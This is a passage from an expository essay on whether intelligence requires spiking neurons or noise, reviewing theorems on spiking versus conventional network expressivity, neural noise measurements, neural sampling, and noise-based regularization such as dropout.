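A single conventional threshold unit cannot do this even for two positions. Let *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> be its weights for the bits of *x*, *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> its weights for the bits of *y*, and θ its threshold. It must respond to matching pairs, so *a*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub> must both be at least θ. It must not respond to mismatched pairs, so *a*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> must both be below θ. This is impossible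 because the first two sums and the last two both add up to *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>, which cannot be both at least 2θ and less than 2θ.

Maass proved how many threshold units a network needs by counting the ways it must be able to behave. Fix the list *y* and let *x* contain a single 1. The right answer is then the bit of *y* in that position, so moving the 1 along *x* reads out the whole of *y*. There are 2<sup>n</sup> possible lists *y*, and the network has to treat each one differently. Changing *y* can only shift the cut-off that a unit applies to the rest of its input, which takes at most *n* values here, so each unit can respond in at most *n* + 1 ways. With *s* units the network can tell apart at most (*n* + 1)<sup>s</sup> lists, which gives:

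$$(n+1)^s \ge 2^n \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \ge \frac{n}{\log_2(n+1)}$$

For 1,000 positions this means at least 101 threshold units, and for 10,000 positions at least 753. The proven minimum is lower for units with continuous outputs. It grows as the square root of *n* for a class that includes the rectifier and as the fourth root of *n* for the standard sigmoid.

Maass found a larger gap with a function called element distinctness, or ED<sub>n</sub>. Given *n* numbers, the function must output 1 if any two are equal and 0 if they all differ by at least 1. In all other cases, any output is allowed. A single spiking neuron can compute this if each number is encoded as the time of an input spike, with the neuron firing when two spikes coincide. A sigmoidal network needs at least (*n* − 4)/2 − 1 hidden units. For 10,000 inputs, a common estimate for the number of synapses on a biological neuron,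 that is at least 4,997 hidden units.

The proof uses the network to test membership. If all the inputs except the first are set to some collection of numbers, the network's output shows whether the first number is in that collection. Changing the collection can produce every possible yes-or-no labelling of *n* − 1 numbers. The mathematician Eduardo Sontag had shown that a network needs roughly one adjustable parameter for every two numbers it can label in every possible way, and here each unit contributes at most one parameter.

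### What the proofs assume

The functions suit neurons with adjustable delays, and the proofs assume conditions that favour the spiking neuron: it has not fired recently, each input neuron fires at most once, and the designer can choose any delays. Maass also noted that a typical cortical neuron probably needs more than two simultaneous spikes to fire, and that about six would be more realistic. He therefore defined a version in which the neuron responds to two blocks of three matching inputs. With 10,000 inputs, a sigmoidal network still needs at least 1,663 hidden units to compute that version.

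The proofs count neurons but leave out how long the computation takes. If each spike's effect lasts 5 ms, the coincidence detector has to space its positions at least 5 ms apart, so it takes half a second to check 100 positions and 50 seconds to check 10,000. Element distinctness is also slow, because 10,000 numbers that all differ by at least 1 need 10,000 well-separated spike times. The single neurons in Maass's largest examples would therefore take far longer than the 100 ms of human vision on which he based his case for spike timing.

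Network size can also be measured by the number of connections. A conventional network can compute CD<sub>n</sub> with one unit per position that detects two 1s, plus a final unit that responds if any of the others do. For 10,000 positions, it needs 10,001 units and 30,000 connections. The spiking neuron needs 20,000 connections, each with a delay that must be set, so the conventional network has only 50% more connections.

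The comparison also covers only feedforward networks whose units take weighted sums. CD<sub>n</sub> is easy for a unit that can multiply its inputs. Multiplying the two lists of bits position by position and adding up the results gives their dot product, which is at least 1 exactly when both lists have a 1 in the same position. Attention in a transformer computes dot products as a basic step, so one attention score followed by a threshold solves the problem.

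Spiking neurons also have weaknesses under some assumptions. If each spike has a rectangular effect, switching on and off abruptly, then no spiking network of any size can decide whether *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> = *x*<sub>3</sub> for real numbers between 0 and 1, which three threshold units can do. The limitation disappears when the effect rises and falls gradually, as it does in biological neurons, because incoming spikes can then shift the firing time smoothly. But gradual effects also make the neurons in a layer fire at slightly different moments, so the network needs extra neurons to synchronize their spikes before it can do ordinary logic.

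### Universality and jumps

Biccari (2025), in *Spiking Neural Networks*, gives a universal approximation theorem for LIF neurons. His proof starts from a conventional network with one hidden layer that already approximates the target function. For each hidden unit, he chooses spike times that bring the voltage of an output neuron to the value that unit would have received. The output neurons never fire or reset, and a final conventional layer applies the usual nonlinear function to their voltages and adds up the results.

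The proof therefore relies on the universality of conventional networks. It also has a gap, because it chooses the last layer's spike times directly without showing that the earlier layers can produce them. In the architecture Biccari describes, the whole input enters through a single neuron, whose spikes depend on one weighted sum of the input values. Two inputs with the same weighted sum must produce the same output, so the network cannot approximate every function of two or more variables. More input neurons, each with its own weights, would remove this limit. Maass had already proved universality for a broader family of spiking neurons, so the general claim does not depend on this proof.

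Singh, Fono and Kutyniok (2023), in *Expressivity of Spiking Neural Networks*, compared spiking networks with networks of rectifiers (ReLU networks). In their model, each neuron fires once, and each spike makes the receiving neuron's voltage rise or fall linearly from then on. They showed that both kinds of network compute piecewise linear functions, which means the possible inputs divide into regions and the output follows a single linear formula within each.

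They also showed that a spiking network can reproduce any ReLU network exactly on a bounded range of inputs, with a moderate increase in size. By their formula, a ReLU network with 10 layers of 100 units (1,100 units including the inputs) becomes a spiking network with 2,928 neurons in 28 layers.

Spiking networks differ in that they can also compute discontinuous functions, whose output can jump when the input barely changes. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1 unit. One input starts raising its voltage by 1 unit per millisecond at time zero, and another starts doing the same at 3 ms. An inhibitory input cancels the first from time *s* onward. If *s* is 1 ms, the voltage just reaches the threshold and the neuron fires at 1 ms. If *s* is 0.99 ms, the voltage stops at 0.99 units until the second input arrives, and the neuron fires at 3.01 ms. Changing *s* by 0.01 ms therefore shifts the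 spike by about 2 ms.

A ReLU network cannot produce an exact jump because its output is continuous. With two rectifiers, it can produce a steep ramp that gives the wrong value only in an arbitrarily narrow band. Threshold units, the oldest conventional units, produce exact jumps, and so does a language model when it picks one token from a list of probabilities. Producing jumps therefore does not require spikes. A spiking neuron is also very sensitive to noise near a jump.

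### Counting the pieces

The number of linear regions is a common measure of how complicated a function a network can represent. A spiking network enters a different linear region when a different set of incoming spikes arrives in time to affect the output. A spiking neuron with *d* inputs and positive weights has one region for every non-empty set of inputs that might arrive before it fires, or 2<sup>d</sup> − 1 regions. With 10 inputs it has 1,023 regions, while a single rectifier has two.

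Singh, Fono and Kutyniok showed that a ReLU network could copy one such neuron with a number of units that grows no faster than 8<sup>d</sup>. This is an upper limit, and a much smaller network may be enough. When all the weights are equal, for example, the network can sort the spike times and work out when the neuron would fire if only the first spike counted, then the first two, and so on. It then takes the earliest result. For 10 inputs, a simple sorting procedure needs 45 comparisons, and finding the earliest result needs nine more. A few ReLU units can carry out each comparison, so a few hundred units can reproduce all 1,023 regions.

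*Polyhedral Geometry of Time-to-First-Spike Neural Networks* (Singh, Montúfar and Kutyniok, 2026) explains why the regions are numerous yet easy to compute. The formulas for all 2<sup>d</sup> − 1 regions depend on just *d* adjustable quantities, the ratios of the weights to the threshold, so adjusting one region affects others.

They then counted regions for whole layers of neurons with positive weights, and neither kind of network wins everywhere. If the number of inputs *d* stays fixed while the number of hidden neurons *m* grows, the maximum for a spiking layer grows as *m*<sup>d−1</sup> and for a ReLU layer as *m*<sup>d</sup>. If *m* stays fixed and the number of inputs grows, the ReLU layer stops at 2<sup>m</sup> regions, while the spiking layer can have at least (*m* + 1)<sup>d</sup> − *m*<sup>d</sup>. Their formulas give these figures for two sizes of network:

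| Network | Spiking layer, maximum regions | ReLU layer, maximum regions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 inputs, 1,000 hidden units | at most 41 million | 167 million |
| 20 inputs, 10 hidden units | at least 5.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1,024 |

The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers in both kinds of network. Singh, Montúfar and Kutyniok built a spiking block that folds several regions onto the same range of outputs, so that the next block divides all of them again. Stacking three blocks that each make four regions gives 64. Dold, Elbrächter and Petersen (2026) pointed out in *Upper Bounds on the Number of Causal Pieces in Spiking Neural Networks* that each block squeezes the differences between spike times into a smaller interval, so in practice noise or limited timing precision may blur the regions together.

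Dold and his co-authors looked for the maximum number of causal pieces a spiking network could have. A causal piece is a region where the same neurons and connections produce the output. Their limits come partly from a constraint on spikes within a layer. If neuron A fires before neuron B and both receive the same spikes at the same times, then every spike that reached A before it fired also reached B before it fired. With two inputs and two neurons, there are 16 ways to choose which connections matter, but this constraint rules out the two in which A responds only to one input and B only to the other.

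The number of pieces limits how accurate a network can be. For certain smooth functions of one variable, Dold and colleagues give a minimum error inversely proportional to the square of the number of pieces, so doubling the pieces cuts this minimum to a quarter. A network with many pieces may still be inaccurate if they are in the wrong places.

The maximum number of pieces varies widely between spiking models. For a network with *L* layers, *N*<sub>0</sub> inputs and at most *N* neurons per layer, it grows as *N* to the power *L*(*N*<sub>0</sub> − 1) for LIF neurons with instantaneous synapses, and as *N* to the power *LN*<sub>0</sub> for ReLU units. With three layers and ten inputs, the exponents are 27 and 30. If the spiking neurons have no leak, the maximum depends only on the number of inputs, so extra neurons or layers do not increase it. Using spikes does not by itself give a network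 more pieces than a conventional one, because the number depends on the neuron model and the shape of the network.

### From fewer units to a need for spikes

These results don't establish how many conventional units it would take to match a whole brain. A conventional network would need about 430 trillion hidden units if each of the brain's 86 billion neurons computed something as hard as element distinctness on 10,000 inputs, and if the minimum of 4,997 conventional units applied to every neuron separately. But nobody has shown that cortical neurons compute this function, or that the minimum for many neurons together is the sum of the minimums for each. A program could also get the same answers with less computation by simulating the spiking neurons. For each neuron, it would only have to process 10,000 spikes, which takes tens of thousands of simple operations.

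The simulation argument also limits how large the gap can be. A handful of conventional units with feedback can update the voltage of a LIF neuron and decide when it fires. A chain of other units can store its recent spikes and pass each one on after the right delay. If the longest delay is 20 ms and the network updates every 0.1 ms, the chain needs 200 units. A conventional network with feedback therefore needs only a few hundred units per spiking neuron, if steps of 0.1 ms are fine enough for the task. Maass's larger gaps are consistent with this limit, because his neurons need delays or spike times spread over a much longer period and he compared them with networks that have no feedback.

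With delays of up to 20 ms, the 100,000-fold gap that Goodman imagined would require a task that depends on spike timing to within about 0.2 microseconds. General intelligence seems unlikely to depend on such precise timing, because a spike itself lasts about a millisecond and neurons respond to the same input with slightly varying delays.

To show that intelligence needs spikes, a theorem would have to concern something that general intelligence clearly requires, such as working out a rule from a few examples. It would have to cover every practical kind of network without spikes, including those with feedback, multiplication and memory, and prove a gap that no realistic amount of computing resources could close. The small spiking network would also have to keep working when its neurons are noisy. The results from Maass, Singh and Dold fall far short of these requirements. Singh, Montúfar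 and Kutyniok write that separation results between conventional networks and single-spike networks like theirs "remain limited".

Abstraction depends on which function a network learns when several fit the examples, whereas these theorems cover only whether some setting of its weights and delays produces a given function. In the puzzle with coloured grids, "keep the largest shape" and "keep the blue shape" both fit all three examples. Spiking and conventional networks can represent both rules, and we can't tell from proofs about size or linear regions which rule either network would learn.

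## Whether noise adds to what a network can compute

Noise makes some computations harder, especially those that need a long memory, and others easier, such as searching among many possible answers. If a deterministic machine can get the same benefits, general intelligence does not need noise.

### How noisy neurons are

Faisal, Selen and Wolpert (2008) say in *Noise in the nervous system* that a neuron's responses to the same stimulus vary partly because of noise from several sources. *Effect of noise in processing of visual information* divides such sources into cellular and synaptic noise. Cellular noise comes from heat, ion channels (pores in the membrane) that open and close at random, and drifts in a neuron's resting voltage and threshold. Synaptic noise includes accidental releases of transmitter, the chemical that carries a signal across a synapse, and variation in how strongly the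 receiving cell responds.

A neuron's response also varies because other cells send it different input each time. *Self-consistent determination of the spike-train power spectrum in a neural network* distinguishes this quasi-random input from true noise in channels and synapses, and describes the input as the more likely main source of variation in a network. Deterministic cells could also produce quasi-random input, so this variation may not require true noise.

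Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, tested how much noise arises when a single neuron generates spikes. In slices of rat cortex, they blocked the synapses with drugs and repeatedly injected the same current into a cell. When the current was constant for 0.9 seconds, the standard deviation of spike timing was 0.6 ms for the first spike and 31 ms for the last. When the current fluctuated as synaptic input does, all ten cells could fire nearly all their spikes in clusters less than 1 ms wide.

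With a constant input current of 5 nA, the LIF neuron's voltage is rising by only 0.25 mV per millisecond when it reaches the threshold. A disturbance of 0.1 mV therefore shifts the spike by 0.4 ms, and these shifts add up from one spike to the next. If a sudden input raises the voltage by 2 mV per millisecond, the same disturbance shifts the spike by only 0.05 ms, and the next sudden input corrects the timing.

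London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, found a lot of noise in the cortex of living rats. They estimated that one extra spike in a neuron causes about 28 additional spikes in the cells it connects to. By their calculation, a network this sensitive must have random voltage fluctuations of 2.2 to 4.5 mV, which carry no information. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates, since a code based on precise spike timing would require large, sudden inputs, which they rarely saw.

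The two findings are compatible, because a network of reliable cells can still amplify small disturbances. But the amount of noise also depends on what the animal is doing. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice that were actively touching things with their whiskers. More than 70 percent of spikes came in brief periods just after a touch, and the number per touch often varied as little as is mathematically possible. (A neuron that averages half a spike per touch must vary a little, because it cannot fire half a spike.)

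Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, used a detailed simulation of rat cortex and found that random transmitter release made the network chaotic, so that small differences grew quickly. Even weak input from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, could briefly overcome the chaos and produce reliable spike times.

### What noise takes away

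Noise limits how much a network can remember. Suppose a network reads a string of brackets and has to check that every opening bracket has a partner. It could store the number of open brackets as a voltage that starts at 1, halves with each opening bracket and doubles with each closing one. With perfect precision, this voltage could store any count. But after ten opening brackets it is down to about a thousandth, so noise of that size would hide the count from about that point.

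Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that, under mild assumptions about the noise, even an arbitrarily small amount limits an analog network to what a finite automaton can compute. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time. The result covers recurrent networks of both conventional and spiking units, even with unlimited time or infinitely precise weights. A finite automaton cannot check brackets nested to any depth, because deep enough nesting requires more states than it has.

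The noise in the theorem removes only the unlimited power that idealized analog networks get from infinite precision, which no physical machine has. A laptop with a fixed amount of memory is also a finite automaton, though one with an enormous number of states.

Maass and Orponen also proved that noise limits how many inputs a feedforward network can label in every possible way. The limit is very large, but it does not depend on anything after the first hidden layer. Once noise has made two inputs indistinct in that layer, later layers cannot reliably separate them, however many units they have.

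#### Why the first symbol fades

In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag found a stricter limit for Gaussian noise, which is usually small but has no maximum size. A recurrent network with this noise cannot tell whether a string of 0s and 1s begins with 0 if the string can be any length. A finite automaton needs only three states to do this: nothing read yet, began with 0, and began with 1.

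The proof follows two copies of the network. One reads a string that begins with 0 and the other a string that begins with 1, and all later symbols are the same. Because the noise has no maximum size, at every step there is some probability, at least *c*, that it moves the network to a state that does not depend on where the network was before. When this happens, the network loses its memory of the first symbol. The difference between the two copies' chances of answering "yes" therefore shrinks with each further symbol. After *r* of them:

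$$\text{difference} \le (1-c)^r$$

Suppose the network should answer "yes" at least 75 percent of the time when the string begins with 0 and at most 25 percent of the time otherwise. The difference must then stay at 0.5 or more. If *c* is 1 percent, the network fails after 69 further symbols at the latest. If *c* is one in a million, the limit is about 693,000 symbols. For long strings, only the last few symbols can affect the answer, so the network can still recognize strings that end with 0.

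#### How error correction preserves a memory

A network with Gaussian noise can retain the first symbol for a very long time, but not forever. Suppose a unit stores the symbol as +1 or −1, and every step adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors simply add up, they typically reach 1 after 100 steps, and the symbol becomes hard to read.

If the unit returns to the nearer of +1 and −1 after each step, small errors cannot add up, and only a single disturbance larger than 1 can flip the memory. This has a probability of about 8 × 10<sup>−24</sup> per step. At 1,000 steps a second, the first flip would take about four trillion years on average.

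If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 instead, the memory flips about every 32 seconds. Three copies corrected by majority vote after every step would last about four days, provided the voting made no errors. If the noise has a maximum size, the memory can be perfect. Maass and Orponen proved that a recurrent network can recognize any pattern a finite automaton can, without mistakes, if the noise stays below a limit that depends on the pattern.

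Networks without feedback are easier to protect from noise. Maass and Sontag showed that multiplying all the weights and thresholds in a feedforward network of threshold units by a large enough factor makes the network as reliable as desired, without adding units. Noise of size 1 can easily push a weighted sum that is 0.4 above the threshold below it, but not after multiplication by 100 raises that margin to 40. This assumes that the noise does not grow with the signal.

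Spikes can help with error correction because they are all-or-none and the axon keeps restoring them to full size. *On the computational power of noisy spiking neurons* (Maass, 1996) showed how networks of noisy spiking neurons can simulate any logic circuit or finite automaton with arbitrarily high reliability. For strings of fixed length, this is consistent with Maass's result with Sontag, which rules out only memory that lasts no matter how long the string is. But the bits in a digital computer have the same advantage as spikes, so the need for error correction is an argument for discrete states, not spikes in particular.

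### Machines with a random source

In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro studied whether an error-free computer with unlimited memory could solve more problems if it had a source of random 0s and 1s. They proved that if the probability of a 1 is a number that an ordinary computer can calculate, such as one half, the computer can't solve any more problems than it could without the random source.

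An ordinary computer can replace the coin by trying every possible sequence of flips. If a program that uses coin flips gives the right answer more than half the time, the ordinary computer can run it on each sequence and take the majority answer. The coin is therefore unnecessary in principle, but this method can be hopelessly slow, since a program that flips the coin 100 times has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible sequences.

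Randomness might therefore still save time. For decades, the fastest known methods for testing whether a large number is prime relied on random choices. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found the first deterministic method whose running time also grows only moderately with the number of digits. Many computer scientists suspect that deterministic methods can always replace random ones with only a moderate increase in running time, but nobody has proved it. In practice, programmers use pseudorandom numbers, which work well for almost all purposes.

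The theorem doesn't cover a coin whose bias is a number that no computer could calculate. A machine could estimate such a bias from many flips and learn digits that an ordinary computer could never produce. But learning even the twentieth binary digit would take hundreds of billions of flips, and the bias would have to stay constant to about one part in a million. Nobody has shown that neurons contain anything like such a coin, or that people can solve problems that require one.

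### Sampling from many possibilities

The most developed argument that noise is useful comes from neural sampling, the theory that a network's fluctuating activity draws samples from a probability distribution it has learned. Lars Buesing and colleagues worked out a version for spiking neurons in 2011. In their model, a neuron has the value 1 for a short time after each spike and 0 otherwise, so the network's activity at any moment is a list of 0s and 1s. The network visits each list with roughly the probability that the distribution assigns to it.

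Korcsak-Gorzo, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Cortical oscillations support sampling-based computations in spiking neural networks*, give the rule each neuron follows. If *B* is the neuron's own bias and *W*<sub>i</sub> is the weight of its connection from neuron *i*, whose value is *z*<sub>i</sub>, the probability that it has the value 1 is:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-\left(B + \sum_i W_i z_i\right)/T\right]}$$

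Here *T* is a "temperature" that sets how random the neuron is, in units where the Boltzmann constant from the original formula equals 1.

For example, suppose two neurons, A and B, stand for two ways of seeing an ambiguous drawing, as a duck or as a rabbit. Each has a bias of 1, the connection between them has a weight of −3 because the readings conflict, and *T* is 1. If B is silent, A is active with a probability of 73 percent. If B is active, A's total input is −2 and the probability falls to 12 percent. B follows the same rule, and the pair settles into these long-run frequencies:

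| State | Share of time | Share if extra evidence raises A's bias to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither active | 15% | 8% |
| Only A (duck) | 40% | 61% |
| Only B (rabbit) | 40% | 22% |
| Both active | 5% | 8% |

Another part of the brain could estimate how likely each reading is from how often the pair is in each state. With 100 independent samples, the estimate for the duck would typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 by about half a point.

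Without noise, the pair would get stuck in one state. Suppose each neuron becomes active whenever its total input is above zero. If both start inactive and A updates first, A becomes active and keeps B inactive from then on. The network then shows only the duck, although the rabbit is just as likely.

A program can also calculate the four frequencies directly, as the table does. But the number of states doubles with each added neuron, so a network of 60 has more than 10<sup>18</sup>. Sampling is useful because it gives an approximate answer without going through every state. Language models similarly use pseudorandom numbers to pick each token, and their "temperature" setting has the same effect as *T*.

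### Weak signals and endless loops

Noise can also help a neuron detect a weak signal, an effect called stochastic resonance. Suppose a signal makes a neuron's voltage swing slowly between −58 and −52 mV, and the threshold is −50 mV. Without noise the neuron never fires. Gaussian noise sometimes pushes the voltage over the threshold:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of being above threshold at the signal's high point | Chance at its low point |
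|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mV | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 2 mV | 16% | 0.003% |
| 20 mV | 46% | 34% |

With a moderate amount of noise, a neuron spikes mainly at the high points of the signal. With too little noise it hardly spikes, and with too much it spikes almost as often at the low points. Researchers have observed this effect in experiments on nervous systems as well as in models.

The neuron needs noise only because its threshold is too high for the signal. With a threshold of −55 mV, it would detect the same signal without noise. A population of noisy neurons can also represent the signal's strength, because the number that fire rises gradually as the signal gets stronger. But a population with a range of thresholds could do that without noise.

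Noise can also get a search out of a loop. Suppose two units each copy the other's last value at the same moment. If one starts at 1 and the other at 0, they swap values forever. If each unit copies wrongly 5 percent of the time, they first agree after about ten steps on average. They would agree after a single update if they took turns, so noise is one of several remedies.

Jovin Langenegger and colleagues at IBM used this effect in 2023 in a device they called an in-memory factorizer. The device receives a long list of numbers made by multiplying the codes for several attributes of an object, such as shape, colour and position. It has to find the original codes. Three attributes with 100 options each give a million combinations. The device keeps a guess for each attribute and repeatedly improves each guess using the others.

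A deterministic version of this search can repeat the same wrong guesses forever. The IBM device did its arithmetic inside memory components whose electrical properties fluctuate, and the fluctuations broke such loops. Langenegger and colleagues reported solving problems at least 100,000 times larger than would otherwise be possible. This is a better example for advocates of noise than detecting a weak signal, because separating an object's attributes is relevant to abstraction. But any variation that breaks the loop would work, including pseudorandom numbers. Using the device's own noise requires almost no extra resources.

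### Deterministic networks that supply their own noise

Two studies tested whether neural sampling needs random components. Jordan, Petrovici and colleagues (2017), in *Deterministic networks for probabilistic computing*, began with the practical problem that giving every neuron its own noise source takes a lot of resources. They simulated a sampling network of 100 units, each receiving input from 200 of the same 222 random sources. Two units therefore shared about 180 sources on average, which made them vary together and distorted the distribution they sampled.

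The researchers then replaced the random sources with a recurrent network of deterministic units, and the errors fell almost to the level of a network in which each unit had private noise. The errors fell because inhibitory units reduce activity when many units in the noise-generating network become active together, and this cancels most of the shared variation. The method also worked for spiking neurons and for a network that generated handwritten digits. It failed when the noise-generating network was so densely connected that its activity froze or its neurons fired in synchrony.

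This system was not completely deterministic, because the non-spiking units in the sampling network still updated at random times. Dold, Bytschok and colleagues (2019), in *Stochasticity from function*, removed the remaining randomness. They simulated 100 networks of six deterministic LIF neurons, each network with its own distribution to learn. Each network did its own task and sent some of its spikes to the others, which received them as apparent noise. The only random choices were in setting up the simulation.

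Spikes from a working network differ from ideal noise in two ways, and a network receiving them could correct for both. The spikes often come in regular bursts, which narrows the spread of the receiving neuron's voltage and makes its response too sharp. Rescaling the weights fixes this. Two neurons may also receive correlated spikes, which makes them fire together too often or too rarely. This has the same effect as an extra connection between them, so learning can compensate by changing the weight of the connection they already have.

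After training, the deterministic networks sampled about as accurately as networks with ideal random input. The median error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (which is zero for a perfect match), was 0.00106 for the deterministic networks and 0.00105 for those with random input. A coin that lands heads about 52 percent of the time differs from a fair coin by about the same amount.

Dold and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 four-neuron networks on BrainScaleS, a neuromorphic system with analog circuits. The error was 0.040 without added noise and 0.025 with it. This result is weaker evidence that sampling doesn't require physical randomness, because analog circuits have some noise of their own. In a larger simulation, four networks learned to recognize and generate images of letters and digits. Their median accuracy was 91.5 percent, compared with 94.0 percent for conventional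 Boltzmann machines, whose states are drawn at random.

These experiments used small networks and simple tasks, and several researchers worked on both studies. But one working example is enough to show that networks can sample from a distribution without any random components. Sampling requires activity that varies in the right way, which a complicated deterministic system can provide.

It is less clear how real brains sample. Jordan and colleagues argue that ion channels produce voltage fluctuations of only microvolts, while sampling needs millivolts. Synapses vary much more, but Dold and colleagues think this variation largely averages out over many contacts. However, random transmitter release was a critical source of variation in the simulation by Nolte and colleagues, which suggests otherwise. Brains may therefore use physical noise for sampling, even though a machine doesn't have to.

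### When variation has to be unpredictable

Some tasks require behaviour that others cannot predict. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random in each round, with equal probability for each option, cannot lose on average. An opponent who knew a deterministic player's program and starting value could win every round. *Exploiting noise as a resource for computation and learning* lists unpredictability, creativity and probabilistic decisions among the benefits that early neuroscientists saw in the brain's noise.

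Variation can also break a tie between identical machines. Suppose two identical robots meet in a corridor and both step to the same side. If they run the same deterministic program from the same state and see the same thing, they will block each other forever. A coin flip would solve the problem, but so would different serial numbers or pseudorandom numbers with different starting values.

Physical randomness matters most in cryptography. Anyone who learns or guesses a pseudorandom generator's starting value can reproduce a secret key made with it. Security engineers therefore take the starting value from a physical source, such as electrical noise. This protects against an attacker but gives the computer no new ability to reason or form abstractions.

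People are also poor at inventing random digits. They tend to avoid repeats and fall into patterns. A machine that matched people across most cognitive tasks would not have to be less predictable than they are, and an ordinary pseudorandom generator already produces digits that are harder to predict than theirs.

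## Whether noise is needed for learning and generalization

A deterministic network might be able to compute everything a noisy one can but still learn less well. Noise can keep a network from memorizing its training examples, push its units toward all-or-none codes, and make a learner try actions it otherwise never would. In each case, a deterministic method may have the same effect.

### Noise as a penalty on steep functions

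A network overfits when it fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones. For example, the heights and weights of ten people might lie near a straight line. A flexible network can learn a curve that swings up and down to pass through all ten points, but it may predict absurd weights for the heights in between. Regularization is any method that discourages overfitting.

One such method adds a small random number to each input every time the network sees it. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out why this helps. Let *y*(*x*) be the network's output for the input *x*, *t* the right answer, and ξ (xi) the noise, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of η (eta). If the noise is small, it changes the output by about the noise times the slope:

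$$y(x+\xi) \approx y(x) + \xi\,y'(x)$$

Squaring the error and averaging over the noise gives:

$$\text{average of } [y(x+\xi)-t]^2 \approx [y(x)-t]^2 + \eta^2\,[y'(x)]^2$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary error, and the second penalizes the slope. A fuller calculation also includes a curvature term, but Bishop showed that with plenty of data this term vanishes at the function that minimizes the total.

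For example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and two curves pass exactly through a training point. Without noise, both have zero error there. With noise, the average squared error is 0.01 for a curve with a slope of 1 and 0.25 for a curve with a slope of 5, so training favours the flatter curve.

A programmer can instead add the slope penalty directly, which Bishop recommended as a practical alternative to noise. He also described a third method, which trains the network normally and then corrects its weights. The three methods are equivalent when the noise is small, so a network can get the same effect without any randomness.

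Training with small input noise makes a network ignore small changes, which is a modest kind of abstraction. In the puzzle with coloured grids, slightly varying the shade of each shape would not help a network choose between "keep the largest" and "keep the blue one". Randomly recolouring the shapes would help, because "keep the blue one" would then usually give the wrong answer. But whoever recolours them must already know that colour is irrelevant, and the recolouring need not be random, since going through the colours in a fixed order would work just as well.

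### Dropout and random spikes

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is a stronger kind of noise. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) explains its effect with a network that reads handwritten digits. Suppose one unit detects vertical lines and its neighbour relies on it to recognize a 1. If dropout sometimes switches off the first unit, other units have to learn to detect vertical lines too, so the network no longer depends on any single unit.

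If dropout switches off half the units on average, the rest double their outputs to compensate. Suppose a unit needs a total input of 1. If one other unit supplies all of it, the total is either 0 or 2, and dropout adds 1 to the average squared error. If ten units supply 0.1 each, dropout adds only 0.1. Training therefore spreads the evidence over many units.

For a single weighted sum like this one, a programmer could again replace the noise with a penalty. This is harder in deep networks. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) notes that dropout in deep models is not equivalent to weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. It describes dropout as a way to average many networks with little computation. A layer of 100 units has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible selections of active units. Each selection makes a smaller network, and all these networks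 share the same weights. After training, the whole network runs without dropout and approximates their average.

Hinton, in *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, suggested that random spikes help the brain avoid overfitting. A person has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and lives for about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or 100,000 synapses per second of experience. A network with so many connections and so little data could easily overfit. Hinton argued that strong noise makes such a large network usable, and that when data are scarce, sending random spikes is better than sending exact values.

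He favoured Poisson spikes, which occur at random moments with a given average rate. The variance of a Poisson spike count equals its average, so one neuron that averages ten spikes adds as much variance as ten neurons that average one spike each. If the noise instead grew in proportion to the signal, as it does with dropout, the one neuron could add ten times as much variance as the ten combined. Poisson noise therefore does not discourage codes in which only a few neurons are active.

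In his interview with Clark, Hinton presented this as one theory of why neurons spike and said that nobody knows. It cannot apply to every neuron, since Hires and colleagues found spike counts in mouse cortex that varied less than a Poisson process would. It is also an argument for noise rather than for spikes, because a programmer can add Poisson noise to a conventional unit's output. Dropout helps less when a network has extremely few labelled examples, according to *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning*. This makes noise a doubtful explanation of how people learn a new concept from one or two examples.

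### A spiking network trained with noise

In *Exploiting noise as a resource for computation and learning* (2023), Ma, Yan and Tang compared spiking networks with and without noise in each neuron's voltage. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, one of their noisy networks classified 93.9 percent of images correctly, compared with 91.9 percent for the same design without noise.

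The noisy networks also handled disturbances better. When the researchers altered spikes inside networks trained on recordings from an event camera (a sensor that reports changes in brightness), the noisy version led in accuracy by 4.5 percent under a weak disturbance and by 46.3 percent under one four times as strong. This is not very surprising, because the noisy networks had learned to work with unreliable spikes.

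Noise also makes spiking networks easier to train. Suppose a neuron's voltage is 0.5 mV below its threshold. Without noise, raising the voltage by 0.1 mV still produces no spike, so the gradient is zero and gives gradient descent no direction to move in. If the voltage has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 mV, the same increase raises the probability of a spike from 31 to 34 percent, which provides a nonzero gradient for training.

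Deterministic spiking networks are usually trained with a surrogate gradient, a smooth slope that replaces the spike's abrupt jump during training. Ma and colleagues showed that this is a special case of their noise-based method. A deterministic network can therefore be trained with the slope that noise would have produced, without any noise.

Noise improved the accuracy of these spiking networks, but this doesn't show that a network needs noise to reach the same accuracy. Other researchers have reached higher accuracy on the same photographs with conventional networks trained without noise.

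### Training without random batches

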